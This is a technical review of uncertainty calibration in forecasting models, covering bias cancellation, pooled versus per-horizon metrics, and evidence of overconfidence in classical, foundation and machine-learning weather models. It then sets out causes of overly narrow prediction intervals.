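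The gap is minus the squared mean bias, plus the bias in climatological variance, minus twice the covariance bias. This also holds for small ensembles after the (n + 1)/n correction. All three biases are zero for a reliable ensemble, but the gap can also be zero when nonzero biases cancel.

In one of Dirkson and Buehner's experiments, the forecasts had a mean bias of −0.3 and a climatological variance that was 0.09 too large. The squared bias is also 0.09, so the two faults offset each other and spread matched error. Both faults were still visible in the rank histogram, as a slope and a dome.

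Their second experiment passed both checks. They simulated 100,000 forecasts with 50 members each, with no mean bias. The members had a climatological variance of 4 against 1 for the truth, a covariance of 3.3 with each other and a covariance of 1.8 with the truth. The variance bias is 4 − 1 = 3 and the covariance bias is 3.3 − 1.8 = 1.5, so the expected gap is:

3 − 2(1.5) = 0

For a large ensemble, the expected variance and the expected MSE are both 0.7. The rank histogram is also flat, because the errors over all forecasts are normal with the same variance as the ensemble.

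The individual forecasts are nevertheless unreliable. In this joint normal distribution, the truth averages 1.8 ÷ 3.3 = 0.55 times the ensemble mean and varies around that value with a variance of 0.018. When the ensemble mean is 3, the truth is close to 1.6 and the expected squared error is about 1.9. When the ensemble mean is 0, the expected squared error is only 0.018. The ensemble predicts a variance of about 0.7 in both cases, so it underestimates the error in unusual conditions and greatly overestimates it in average ones.

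The true spread is the same every time, so sorting these forecasts by predicted variance would not reveal the problem, but sorting them by the ensemble mean would. Dirkson and Buehner cite earlier work in which this kind of grouping immediately showed that a flat rank histogram was misleading.

Dirkson and Buehner found a similar cancellation of biases in Canada's operational weather ensemble, using five-day temperature forecasts from one summer. In part of the southeastern United States, the members' climatological variance was too large, but a term equal to twice the covariance bias offset the excess. After they removed the mean bias, the ensemble's spread matched its error and the rank histogram was approximately flat. But the ensemble still gave too high a probability to temperatures in the top 5% of the local range.

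They propose checking three differences separately:

- **Mean bias:** the members' mean minus the mean of the truth.
- **Climatological variance bias:** the members' variance over all forecasts minus that of the truth.
- **Predictability bias:** the correlation between two members minus the correlation between a member and the truth.

In the second experiment, these are 0, 3 and 0.825 − 0.9 = −0.075, so the variance bias is obvious. If the analyst uses measurements instead of the truth, they must first subtract the variance of the measurement errors from the variance of the measurements.

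For the demand model, simulated outcomes can replace ensemble members. One check would then be whether simulated demand varies from week to week as much as real demand. The three differences fully describe reliability only if the members and the truth are jointly normal. The method also assumes constant biases over the period.

### Pooling over horizons and places

The same cancellation affects tests based on quantiles. A predicted 10% quantile is the value that the outcome should fall below 10% of the time. Suppose 4% of outcomes fall below it for forecasts made one week ahead, and 16% for forecasts made four weeks ahead. If there are equal numbers of each, the combined share is 10%, so a pooled test finds no error, even though the share at each horizon is off by 6 percentage points.

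*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) examines this problem with 14 pretrained models and 55 dataset configurations. Its authors compare the share of outcomes below each predicted quantile with the intended share, for quantiles from 10% to 90%, and average the absolute differences. They calculate this error in several ways and prove that the results always have the same order:

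pooled error ≤ average error by horizon ≤ average quantile-conditioned error ≤ largest quantile-conditioned error at any horizon

The quantile-conditioned error compares forecasts with similar predicted quantiles at the same horizon. The order arises because positive and negative errors can cancel only when they are averaged before taking absolute values. For a model called TiRex, the four errors averaged 5.0, 8.0, 11.6 and 18.0 percentage points across the datasets.

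Across all the models and datasets, the error was 40% higher on average when measured separately at each horizon. Part of any such increase comes from chance, for the same reason that a perfect model has a positive ENCE. Among model and dataset pairs with at least 50 forecast windows, the difference between horizons was statistically significant in 86%, and the further increase from conditioning on the predicted quantile was significant in 69%. For TiRex, about half of that further increase remained after the part expected from estimation noise was subtracted.

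In one example, when a model called Moirai-Small predicted peaks in hourly air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its predicted 10% quantile. The overall average largely hid this because the errors at low predictions were in the opposite direction. Someone using the model to plan for pollution peaks would need the result for high predictions.

Pooling over places can hide a different problem, because a model can be right at each place and wrong about their average. Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, made ensembles from four machine-learning weather models that normally produce a single forecast. They created each member by making small random changes to the model's weights. Their ten-day forecasts had the following spread-skill ratios, averaged over seven weather variables:

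| Model | Single grid points | Spatial mean |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 1.08 | 3.2 |
| AIFS | 1.11 | 2.5 |
| Aurora | 0.94 | 1.6 |
| SFNO | 0.97 | 0.66 |

At single points, all four ratios are close to 1. For the spatial mean, GraphCast's spread is more than three times its error, which makes its predicted variance about ten times too large. Adamov and colleagues explain that each member keeps the same changed weights throughout the forecast, so its whole field shifts in one direction, and averaging over the map does not remove the shift. SFNO's spread for the spatial mean is too small.

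A planner faces the same issue with a season's total demand, so the analyst should calculate z-scores for the totals, using predicted variances from joint draws. This leaves fewer cases to test, since 100 weeks contain only 25 non-overlapping four-week totals.

### When calibration metrics disagree

Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 metrics on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets. They trained an ensemble of five neural networks on each dataset, then used each metric to rank the datasets by how good the predictions were. Scores such as the log score and the continuous ranked probability score mostly gave similar rankings to each other. Metrics based on bins or on coverage at several levels also mostly agreed with each other, though the ENCE, which is in this group, agreed less closely. But rankings often differed between the two groups, and on the real datasets some cases were in nearly opposite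 order.

The metrics also disagreed about whether recalibration helped. Wibbeke and colleagues recalibrated the predictions for the real datasets with four established methods and counted a metric as changed if it moved by more than 3%. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one metric improved and another got worse. A developer could therefore make almost any of these adjustments look successful by choosing which metric to report.

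Part of the reason is that the metrics measure different things. Scores such as the log score reward accuracy and sharpness as well as calibration. The demand example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model makes the same forecasts but predicts a variance of 6.8 every week. Its predicted variance equals the overall MSE, so its ENCE is 0 when the analyst bins by predicted variance, compared with 0.21 for the original. But its average log score is worse, at 2.38 against the original's 2.29. If the analyst bins by calm and busy weeks instead, the second model's ENCE rises to 0.36.

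The metrics also differ in sensitivity. If a model's normal predictive distributions are correct, shrinking every standard deviation by 10% raises the ENCE from 0 to 0.11 in a very large sample. It raises the expected log score by only about 0.012, which is easy to miss when models also differ in accuracy.

Wibbeke and colleagues tested which metrics were right by generating predictions that were calibrated by construction and then distorting them. The coverage metrics almost always detected standard deviations that were 10% too small, while most of the scores did not. When the distortion varied across cases and affected both the forecasts and their standard deviations, the coverage metrics wrongly indicated an improvement on about half of the datasets. The ENCE detected this distortion fairly consistently, except on the smallest datasets.

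Wibbeke and colleagues recommend the ENCE for general use, with at least 500 to 1,000 cases. Pernot's results show that it must be compared with a baseline for the number of bins. Any weakness in how the analyst groups the cases also affects the ENCE, as the constant-variance model shows. Wibbeke and colleagues advise reporting several metrics, and choosing them before seeing the results would prevent selective reporting. For the stock decision, the most relevant measure is how often demand exceeds the upper limit, calculated separately for calm and busy weeks, because that determines how often the shop runs out.

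## How far models misjudge their errors in practice

Studies of forecast uncertainty report their results in different units. Those that test prediction intervals usually give coverage, while weather modellers give the spread-skill ratio. An analyst can convert both to the measure that came to 1.7 for the demand model, the MSE divided by the predicted variance. A spread-skill ratio of r corresponds to 1/r². For an interval, if the errors are normal and centred on zero, the conversion is:

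MSE ÷ predicted variance = (z for the stated coverage ÷ z for the actual coverage)²

Here z is the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean needed to contain a given share of a normal distribution (1.96 for 95%). The result is approximate because bias and heavy tails also affect coverage.

### Classical time-series models

Exponential smoothing models forecast from past values, giving the most weight to recent ones. *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, summarises measurements he published in 2002. On held-out data, the models' nominal 95% intervals contained between 71% and 87% of outcomes. By the formula above, their squared errors were about 1.7 to 3.4 times the predicted variance. The invented demand model is therefore at the mild end of what Hyndman found in real forecasts. He attributes the intervals' low coverage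 to sources of uncertainty that they leave out.

Chatfield had drawn the same conclusion from the evidence available in 1998. He added that the problem was worst for intervals calculated from theoretical formulas and less severe for those based on past forecast errors or resampling. The airline neural networks described earlier typically made errors about twice as large on new data as on training data. A variance predicted from their training errors would therefore have been only about a quarter of the MSE on new data, and a 95% interval based on it would have contained about 67% of outcomes.

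Chatfield reports a similar result in economics, where the intervals of ten models all missed the 1990 oil price. The exercise covers only one price in one year, so it cannot show how often economic forecasts fail like this or at which horizons.

### Foundation models and their baselines

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found much less overconfidence in newer models. It tested five time-series foundation models (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong) on data about reviews, shopping, glucose levels, heart rates, crime and patents. It compared them with two baselines fitted to each dataset: ARIMA, a classical model that forecasts from past values and past errors, and N-BEATS, a neural network.

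Their main measure, the pooled error described earlier, covers quantiles from 10% to 90%. For the foundation models, it was generally close to or below 5 percentage points, except on the patent data. To distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, they subtracted actual from stated coverage and averaged the result over 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals. Every model was overconfident on patents. On the other datasets, the foundation models showed no consistent bias either way, while ARIMA and N-BEATS were consistently underconfident.

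An underconfident ARIMA seems to contradict Hyndman's result for exponential smoothing. The choice of intervals may explain part of the difference. Suppose a model issues normal intervals with a predicted variance that is 20% too small, and the errors follow a t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom:

| Stated coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 93% |

This model underestimates its squared error, yet it looks right or slightly underconfident at the levels Adler and colleagues used. Only the 95% interval, the level in Hyndman's figures, is too narrow. An experiment by Adler and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained new output layers for the five foundation models, and the layers that produced normal distributions were consistently underconfident. Layers that produced quantiles, t-distributions or mixtures of distributions had smaller errors,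 with little difference between them.

Heavy tails cannot fully explain why ARIMA was less well calibrated than the foundation models, because the same was true on two artificial series with normal noise. ARIMA can in principle forecast such series perfectly, and its point forecasts were good. The way Adler and colleagues fitted or ran ARIMA may therefore have added to its calibration error, which would make the comparison too favourable to the foundation models.

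### Why two studies of foundation models disagree

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, from 2026, gives a less favourable picture. The results for seven of its 14 models, in percentage points averaged over 55 dataset configurations, were:

| Model | Training objective | Pooled error | Average error by horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | Log-likelihood | 4.8 | 7.8 |
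| TiRex | Quantile loss | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | Quantile loss | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantile loss | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Quantile loss | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | Cross-entropy | 10.2 | 12.4 |
| Sundial-Base | Flow matching | 14.7 | 16.8 |

The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap. TiRex and Chronos-Bolt have pooled errors of about 5 points here, in line with the 2025 results. The least calibrated models, Sundial and the two versions of Chronos-T5, were not in the earlier study. Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes, which corresponds to squared errors about six times the predicted variance.

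The studies also differ in what they measure. Adler and colleagues' claim that foundation models are not systematically overconfident describes an average, and the later study found large errors in opposite directions within such averages. On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, Moirai-Small's pooled coverage error was only 0.8 points, but its coverage varied with the hour of the day being forecast and was off by as much as 38 points at some hours.

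Other errors depended on the size of the forecast. For daily electricity data, outcomes should exceed Moirai-Base's 90% quantile 10% of the time, but they exceeded it in 14% of cases when the quantile was in the lowest fifth of its values and in 5% when it was in the highest fifth. A planner who stocked up to such a quantile would run out too often after low forecasts and hold too much after high ones. The study's examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they are weak evidence of its typical size.

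Repeated values in the data can make a perfect forecast look wrong. In a dataset of car-parts sales, for example, 79% of the values are zero. If the true 10% quantile is zero, far more than 10% of outcomes fall at or below a perfect forecast of it. Excluding every dataset in which a single number makes up more than 5% of the values barely changed the average effect of forecast size, so such cases do not explain the overall result.

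Adler and colleagues suggest that foundation models avoid overconfidence because developers train them with a quantile loss, which penalises quantiles that are too high or too low. The table only partly supports this explanation. Moirai-Large did as well as TiRex with a different objective, log-likelihood, while TimesFM did worse than both despite its quantile loss. Log-likelihood also rewards a correct distribution, so the important feature is probably that the objective scores the whole distribution. Chronos-T5 still had large errors with an objective of this kind.

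Neither study's main measure covers the top and bottom tenths of the distribution, where errors do the most harm. The 2026 study examined these tails for four of its models. About 14% of outcomes exceeded Sundial's 99% quantile, and about 8% exceeded that of Chronos-T5-Small. A planner who stocked up to Sundial's 99% level would expect to run out once in 100 periods but would run out about once in seven. Moirai-Base and Chronos-2 were off by an average of about 1 percentage point at the same level, which is as large as the 1% risk itself.

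### Longer horizons

Many foundation models can forecast only a limited number of steps at once. To forecast further ahead, they predict one block of steps, add it to the input as if it were observed data, and predict the next. Adler and colleagues tested this method with Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 and found that the forecasts were consistently overconfident.

The degree of overconfidence depended on how uncertainty passed from one block to the next. One method continues the forecast separately from each predicted quantile. With blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the share of outcomes inside its intervals was often more than 15 percentage points below the stated share. Another method builds many complete paths by drawing random values from each block's distribution. It was better calibrated but requires more computation. Longer blocks also improved calibration. TiRex and YingLong, which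 can forecast the whole period without feeding one block's predictions into the next, were not significantly over- or underconfident.

The 2026 study confirms that calibration worsens as forecasts get longer. Across the 21 dataset configurations with forecasts of three lengths, the average calibration error was 7.3 points for forecasts of about 49 steps, 12.5 for 491 steps and 14.4 for 737 steps. These are absolute errors, so they do not show whether the forecasts were over- or underconfident.

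### Weather and climate models

The error estimates of machine-learning weather models range from clearly too small to slightly too large. *HRRRCast* (Abdi, Jankov and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that imitates HRRR, a detailed weather model for the United States. The new model's spread-skill ratio averaged 0.6 over selected variables, so its squared errors were about 2.8 times the predicted variance.

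The small ensemble explains little of this gap. Abdi and colleagues used 3 to 10 members and do not mention correcting the ratio for ensemble size. If they made no correction, the adjusted ratio would be 0.63 with 10 members and 0.69 with 3. Bias may explain more, because HRRRCast predicted too few areas of rain.

Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) report in *FourCastNet 3* spread-to-error ratios approaching 1 for a global model with 50 ensemble members, tested on forecasts starting every 12 hours in 2020. The ensemble was slightly too wide for the first 24 hours of the forecast and then too narrow, before its rank histogram gradually flattened.

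McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) obtained an even closer match in *Stochastic Climate Emulation at Reduced Cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*. Their model forecasts weather and climate in daily steps. In nine-member ensembles started on 52 dates in 2020, its spread-skill ratio was within 4% of 1 from the third day onwards for every variable they examined. A version with six-hour steps overestimated its error, with a ratio of 1.15 on day 3 for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns.

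#### Training objectives

FourCastNet 3 and ACE2.5-ERA5 learn from a score that compares several forecasts with each outcome. The main part is the continuous ranked probability score. ACE2.5-ERA5 generates two members, x₁ and x₂, for each training case, and for an outcome y their score is:

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

A lower score is better. The first term lowers the score when the members are close to the outcome, and the second lowers it when the members are far from each other. Over many cases, the score is lowest when the members vary in the same way as the outcomes, so training directly penalises an ensemble that is too narrow or too wide.

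When McGibbon and colleagues trained a version of their model on that score alone, the spread-skill ratio fell to between 0.89 and 0.93 by day 5, and to between 0.75 and 0.89 by day 15. The full model adds a second score for the spatial pattern of the forecast, which the first doesn't measure because it is calculated separately at each location. Bonev and colleagues point out that shuffling the ensemble members independently at every location would produce impossible weather maps without changing the first score. Their model also adds a score for spatial patterns.

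HRRRCast is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a weather map in many small steps. Its training minimises the squared error in removing noise that has been added to real maps. A diffusion model that removes noise perfectly at every step can reproduce the full distribution of outcomes, so this objective does not in itself make an ensemble too narrow. However, the training does not compare the spread of complete forecasts with their errors.

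#### Starting conditions

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and errors in that estimate grow over time. Traditional ensembles represent this uncertainty by starting each member from a slightly different state. HRRRCast and ACE2.5-ERA5 start all their members from the same state and vary only the random numbers inside the model, and Bonev and colleagues leave uncertainty in the starting state to future work. Omitting this uncertainty therefore cannot by itself explain why HRRRCast's ratio is so much lower than the others.

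One difference is that HRRRCast also uses a global weather forecast for the hours ahead as input. If all its ensemble members receive the same global forecast, they share its errors, and those errors add nothing to the spread. Abdi and colleagues plan to vary the starting conditions and add noise at each step of the diffusion process.

The good results for ACE2.5-ERA5 also depend on a favourable test. McGibbon and colleagues started its forecasts from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and scored them against ERA5 too, so the scores left out any error in the starting state relative to the real atmosphere. In live use, all nine members would share that error, so the ensemble would probably be less well calibrated than in the test.

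#### From days to years

A model that was well calibrated over days was not well calibrated over years. McGibbon and colleagues ran three simulations from 1940 onwards with observed sea temperatures and compared each year's average temperature with the real one. If the simulations were calibrated, the real value would exceed all three in about a quarter of years. It did so considerably more often, and the model underestimated how much temperatures vary from year to year. They caution against treating the model's spread as climate uncertainty without further work. Similarly, the ensembles with randomly changed weights, described earlier, had about the right spread at single points but the wrong spread for the average over the map.

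### How common overconfidence is

The table puts the main results on the common scale. The first two rows assume normal errors centred on zero.

| Forecasts | Reported result | MSE ÷ predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 95% intervals contained 71% to 87% | 1.7 to 3.4 |
| Sundial | 80% intervals contained 40% | 6.0 |
| HRRRCast | Spread-skill ratio 0.6 | 2.8 |
| ACE2.5-ERA5 without the spatial score, day 15 | Spread-skill ratio 0.75 to 0.89 | 1.3 to 1.8 |
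| ACE2.5-ERA5, from day 3 | Spread-skill ratio within 4% of 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Six-hourly ACE2.5-ERA5, pressure height, day 3 | Spread-skill ratio 1.15 | 0.8 |

Overconfidence is common in these studies and often large. It is most consistent in classical formula-based intervals and in long forecasts that use their own earlier output as input. The river-flow networks described earlier are among the worst cases, with errors whose standard deviation was 2.1 to 4.4 times that of their spread, although the spread did not include noise.

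There are too many exceptions to treat overconfidence as a general rule. Some foundation models are close to calibrated on average at short horizons. ACE2.5-ERA5 and FourCastNet 3 are close to calibrated for weather at single locations, and several models overestimate their errors. Most of the well-calibrated models were trained with an objective that scores the whole distribution, but so was Chronos-T5, which is not well calibrated. The studies don't cover a random sample of models in use, so they can't be used to estimate what share of models are overconfident.

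Researchers' reporting choices may also make their models look better calibrated than they are. In the main text, Abdi and colleagues say that random noise alone gave HRRRCast "adequate forecast spread". They report the ratio of 0.6 in an appendix, where they call the ensemble under-dispersive. Bonev and colleagues report "excellent probabilistic calibration" in their abstract but mention the swing from too wide to too narrow only in the results. Developers can also choose a favourable metric, since calibration metrics often give conflicting results.

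Other researchers are more open about poor calibration. Guan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) add local detail to coarse climate simulations in *High-Resolution Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator Using Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution*. In their plain-language summary, they describe the resulting ensembles as "not yet well calibrated". McGibbon and colleagues mention the poor year-to-year calibration in their abstract.

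Selection can also make overconfidence look more common than it is, because researchers who propose a remedy for it need overconfident models to demonstrate it on. Comparisons that apply one measure to many models, as the two foundation-model studies do, are less exposed to either bias. But both studies measure quantiles instead of variances, and a model can have nearly correct 80% intervals while underestimating its squared error by a fifth.

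## Why predicted errors come out too small

Chatfield gives five reasons why prediction intervals tend to be too narrow:

- The errors may be skewed or heavy-tailed, and the data may contain outliers or mistakes.
- The model may need inputs that somebody has to forecast first.
- The analyst may have chosen the wrong model.
- Even in the right model, the analyst has to estimate the parameters.
- The process behind the data may change, either within the fitted period or after it.

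He adds that some of these may not apply in a given case. His list leaves out approximations that make a posterior too narrow and shocks that affect many cases at once. Most of the sizes below are ratios of the MSE to the predicted variance. That ratio was 1.7 for the demand model. Figures without a named source come from theory or invented examples.

### Parameters treated as known

Least-squares regression chooses the coefficients that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible. Suppose an analyst fits p coefficients to n cases with a model of the right form. Each residual is the noise in the outcome minus the error in the fitted value. In units of the noise variance, the noise has variance 1 and the error in the fitted values has an average variance of p/n. The two also have an average covariance of p/n, because the fitted values partly follow the noise. The average squared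 residual is therefore 1 − 2p/n + p/n. New outcomes at the same inputs have fresh noise, which is unrelated to the fitted values, so the covariance disappears:

average squared residual = 1 − p/n

average squared error on new outcomes = 1 + p/n

Statisticians call the gap of 2p/n the optimism of the fit. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) explains that for any model this gap depends on how strongly the outcomes influence their own fitted values.

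With 50 cases and 10 coefficients, the two averages are 0.8 and 1.2, a ratio of 1.5. How much of the gap remains depends on how the analyst calculates the predicted variance:

| Method | Predicted variance | Squared error on new outcomes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared residual | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Sum of squared residuals ÷ (n − p) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The same, plus parameter uncertainty | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

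The textbook prediction interval for a regression includes parameter uncertainty, and so does a calculation from posterior samples that keeps all the draws.

New cases usually have new inputs too. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) proves that for least squares, new inputs never lower the average error, whatever the shape of the true relationship. If the inputs are normally distributed and the model has the right form, the average error is 1 + p/(n − p − 1). In the example that is 1.26, nearly 1.6 times the average squared residual.

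A model with more parameters than cases can fit its training data exactly, leaving all its residuals at zero. Patil and colleagues note that some of these models still forecast new cases well, but their residuals can't be used to estimate how well.

According to Chatfield, the usual time-series formulas omit parameter uncertainty because they assume that the parameters are known, and analysts then substitute estimates. He says the effect on coverage is of order 1/n, so doubling the data roughly halves it. He expects it to matter mainly with fewer than about 50 observations, particularly in models with many parameters and at long horizons. Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, call this substitution the "plug-in" method. An exact correction is intractable for these models, so they propose approximations, including one that draws parameter values from an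 approximate posterior.

The horizon matters because an error in a trend accumulates. Suppose demand changes each week by a constant drift plus noise with variance σ², and the analyst estimates the drift as the average of n past changes. The estimate has an error variance of σ²/n. After h weeks the error in the drift has counted h times, so the expected squared error is:

hσ² + h²σ²/n = hσ² × (1 + h/n)

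For a random walk with drift, a formula that treats the drift as known gives an error variance of hσ² at h weeks ahead, where σ² is the variance of the weekly changes. This is too small because it leaves out the error in estimating the drift. If the drift is estimated from 50 past weekly changes, the true error variance is 1.02 times the formula's value for next week and 1.52 times for 26 weeks ahead.

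### Choosing the model on the same data

Formulas that allow for estimated coefficients usually assume that the analyst chose the model before seeing the data. Suppose ten candidate predictors have no effect on demand and are unrelated to each other, and the analyst keeps the one that best fits 50 weeks of data. A useless predictor chosen in advance would lower the sum of squared residuals by one noise variance on average, and the usual formula allows for that. The best of the ten lowers it by about 3.8 noise variances on average. The formula then gives a predicted variance of about 0.96 times the noise variance, while the expected squared error on new weeks is about 1.08 times the noise variance, or 1.12 times the predicted value.

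Real analyses often combine several steps, such as selecting variables, transforming them and removing outliers. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, describes simulations by Adams of 114 ways of combining these steps to build a regression. The outcomes were unrelated to the predictors, so a test of whether the final regression explained anything should have given an average p-value of 0.5. Every strategy that used either of two common methods to select variables had an average p-value below 0.01, which would normally count as strong evidence of a real relationship.

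The effect on prediction intervals can be milder. Hong, Kuffner and Martin (2019), in *On prediction of future insurance claims when the model is uncertain*, simulated regressions with 50 cases and ten correlated predictors, only three of which affected the outcome. Choosing predictors with the Akaike information criterion gave 95% intervals that were slightly too short and contained too few outcomes. This criterion tends to keep useless predictors along with the real ones, which makes the noise estimate too small. A bootstrap correction made coverage slightly worse. Keeping all ten predictors gave the right coverage, with intervals up to 10% longer than those built from only the three real predictors. Hong and colleagues therefore recommend the full model when cases clearly outnumber predictors.

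In time series, the analyst also has to choose how many past values and past errors to include and how many times to difference the series (replace its values with the changes between them). *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016) reports a test on 10,000 simulated series, each with 90 observations for fitting an ARIMA model and ten for testing it. When the software was given the correct structure, the prediction intervals contained only just less than the intended 80% and 95% of test values. When it had to choose the structure from the data, coverage was noticeably lower and fell further as the horizon grew. A wrong choice about differencing would explain the growing gap, because differencing largely determines how the model projects a trend. Real series are harder because, unlike these simulated ones, they may not come from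 an ARIMA model.

### Uncertainty about structure and inputs

Several models can fit the data equally well and still give different forecasts. Draper reanalysed the data that engineers had the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. They had records of damage to rubber seals from 23 earlier flights, all launched at 53 °F or above, and expected a launch temperature of 31 °F. Five of the six regression models he compared fitted the records about equally well but diverged at 31 °F. An earlier analysis had used one of these models to estimate the probability of damage to a joint's main seal, with a variance of 0.028. Averaging over all six models raised the variance to 0.047 and widened the 90% interval from 0.5–1 to 0.33–1.

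Draper's other example is the oil-price exercise that Chatfield summarised, but Draper's account differs from that summary. Draper's calculations concern the price in 1986, not 1990, and the ten models gave only point forecasts, without intervals. A working group of 43 economists and energy experts, which met at Stanford University in 1980, ran every model under 12 scenarios for inputs such as oil supply and economic growth. Under the group's central scenario, the forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel. The actual price was about $13, far below an interval of $27 to $51 that was intended to have 90% coverage but reflected only the differences between models.

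Draper then combined all the models and scenarios, which gave a predicted variance of 895. Differences between scenarios contributed 354 and differences between models 363. Only 178 came from uncertainty within a given model and scenario, which is the 20% that Chatfield cites.

The 20% share depends on an assumption about the uncertainty within each model, which the working group did not estimate. In this calculation, Draper set the standard deviation at 25% of the forecast price. He considered values from 5% to 30%, which would have given shares from about 1% to 26%. In every case, an analyst who relied on one model and one scenario would have missed most of the variance.

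The combined distribution had a mean of $46 and a standard deviation of about $30. The actual price was only 1.1 standard deviations below the mean, but it was also below the 1% quantile of $14. Much of the added variance came from scenarios with very high prices, which did little to raise the predicted probability of a price collapse.

Uncertainty in a model's inputs can add to its forecast error. Suppose demand rises by b units per degree and the temperature forecast has an error variance of τ². Using that forecast adds b²τ² to the expected squared error of the demand forecast. If b is 0.5, the noise variance is 4 and the temperature forecast has a typical error of 2 degrees, this adds 1, which makes the expected squared error 1.25 times the noise variance. At a longer horizon, with a typical temperature error of 4 degrees, the expected squared error is twice the noise variance.

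The predicted variance leaves out the error in the temperature forecasts when the analyst fits the model to measured temperatures and then treats forecast temperatures as exact. According to Chatfield, models with additional inputs need not forecast better than models that use only a series' own past, partly because the inputs must be forecast too.

### Approximate posteriors

Drawing samples from the exact posterior of a large model can take too long. Variational inference instead finds the closest distribution within a simpler family, commonly a "mean-field" family that treats the parameters as independent of each other. The measure of closeness penalises an approximation heavily for including values that the posterior almost rules out, but much less for leaving out plausible ones, so the approximation is usually too narrow.

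A mean-field approximation can be centred in the wrong place as well as too narrow. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) gives an example with two quantities whose joint distribution is shaped like a banana. One of them has a true mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 3, but the approximation gives about −0.4 and 1. Used as a forecast, the approximation would predict a variance of 1, but its expected squared error would be 9 + 1.6², or about 11.6.

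A narrow posterior does not make every predicted variance too small. Suppose promotions and holidays usually fall in the same weeks. The data then determine their combined effect well but not their separate effects. Let each effect have a posterior variance of 1 and let their correlation be −0.9. The mean-field approximation gives each effect a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and no correlation. With a noise variance of 4, the results are:

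| Week | Exact parameter uncertainty | Mean-field parameter uncertainty | Exact total ÷ mean-field total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion only | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.19 |
| Promotion and holiday | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.96 |

The approximation understates uncertainty in the unusual week and slightly overstates it in the usual one. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that this pattern holds for Bayesian linear regression with known noise and the same independent prior for every coefficient. The mean-field parameter uncertainty is never smaller than the exact one when averaged over inputs like those in the training data, and never larger when averaged over inputs that are equally likely to point in any direction. The proof does not cover neural networks, but the result suggests that variational methods are more likely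 to cause overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

The size of the error depends on how strongly the parameters depend on each other in the posterior. *A Mean Field Approach to Empirical Bayes Estimation in High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2023) identifies conditions under which mean-field methods recover each parameter's variance correctly, at least on average, although the methods still omit the covariances between parameters.

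Dropout, another shortcut for neural networks, randomly switches off some of the network's units. The analyst repeats the forecast many times and uses the spread of the results as a measure of parameter uncertainty. Suppose a linear model switches off each input with probability r and scales up the remaining inputs to compensate. An input x with weight w then contributes a variance of w²x² × r/(1 − r), which doesn't depend on the number of cases used to estimate the weight. With r = 0.1, w = 3 and x = 1, the contribution is 1 whether the weight came from ten weeks of data or 10,000. An input with an estimated effect near zero contributes almost nothing, even if its true effect is very uncertain.

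Jiménez and colleagues add that dropout limits how closely a network can fit the data, which causes a bias that the variation between forecasts does not include.

With enough data, the variational approximation may matter less than the model's form. In *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, Wang and Blei (2019) compare the distance between the variational and exact predictive distributions with the distance between the exact predictive distribution and the true distribution of outcomes. Under standard conditions, the first distance shrinks to zero as the data grow, because the variational and exact posteriors concentrate on the same parameter values. The second distance does not shrink to zero if the model is misspecified.

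In a test, Wang and Blei fitted a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, to counts that varied more than that. As the dataset grew, variational inference predicted new data about as well as a method that samples from the exact posterior. They therefore advise analysts who want good predictions to improve the model before the approximation. Their theory assumes that the number of main parameters stays fixed as the data grow, so it does not directly apply to networks that developers enlarge as they collect more data.

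### A wrong model with plenty of data

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, illustrate misspecification with a normal model whose mean is unknown and whose noise variance is fixed at 1. Suppose the true variance is 4 and the analyst uses a flat prior. After n observations, the posterior variance of the mean is 1/n and the predicted variance is 1 + 1/n. The expected squared error is 4 + 4/n:

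| Observations | Posterior variance of the mean | Predicted variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 4.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.001 | 4.004 |

With more data, the model becomes more certain of the mean, but the squared error is always four times the predicted variance. A Bayesian posterior describes uncertainty about which parameter values fit best, and more data reduce that uncertainty even when no values fit well. McLatchie and colleagues propose a different kind of posterior that stays wide in some of these cases.

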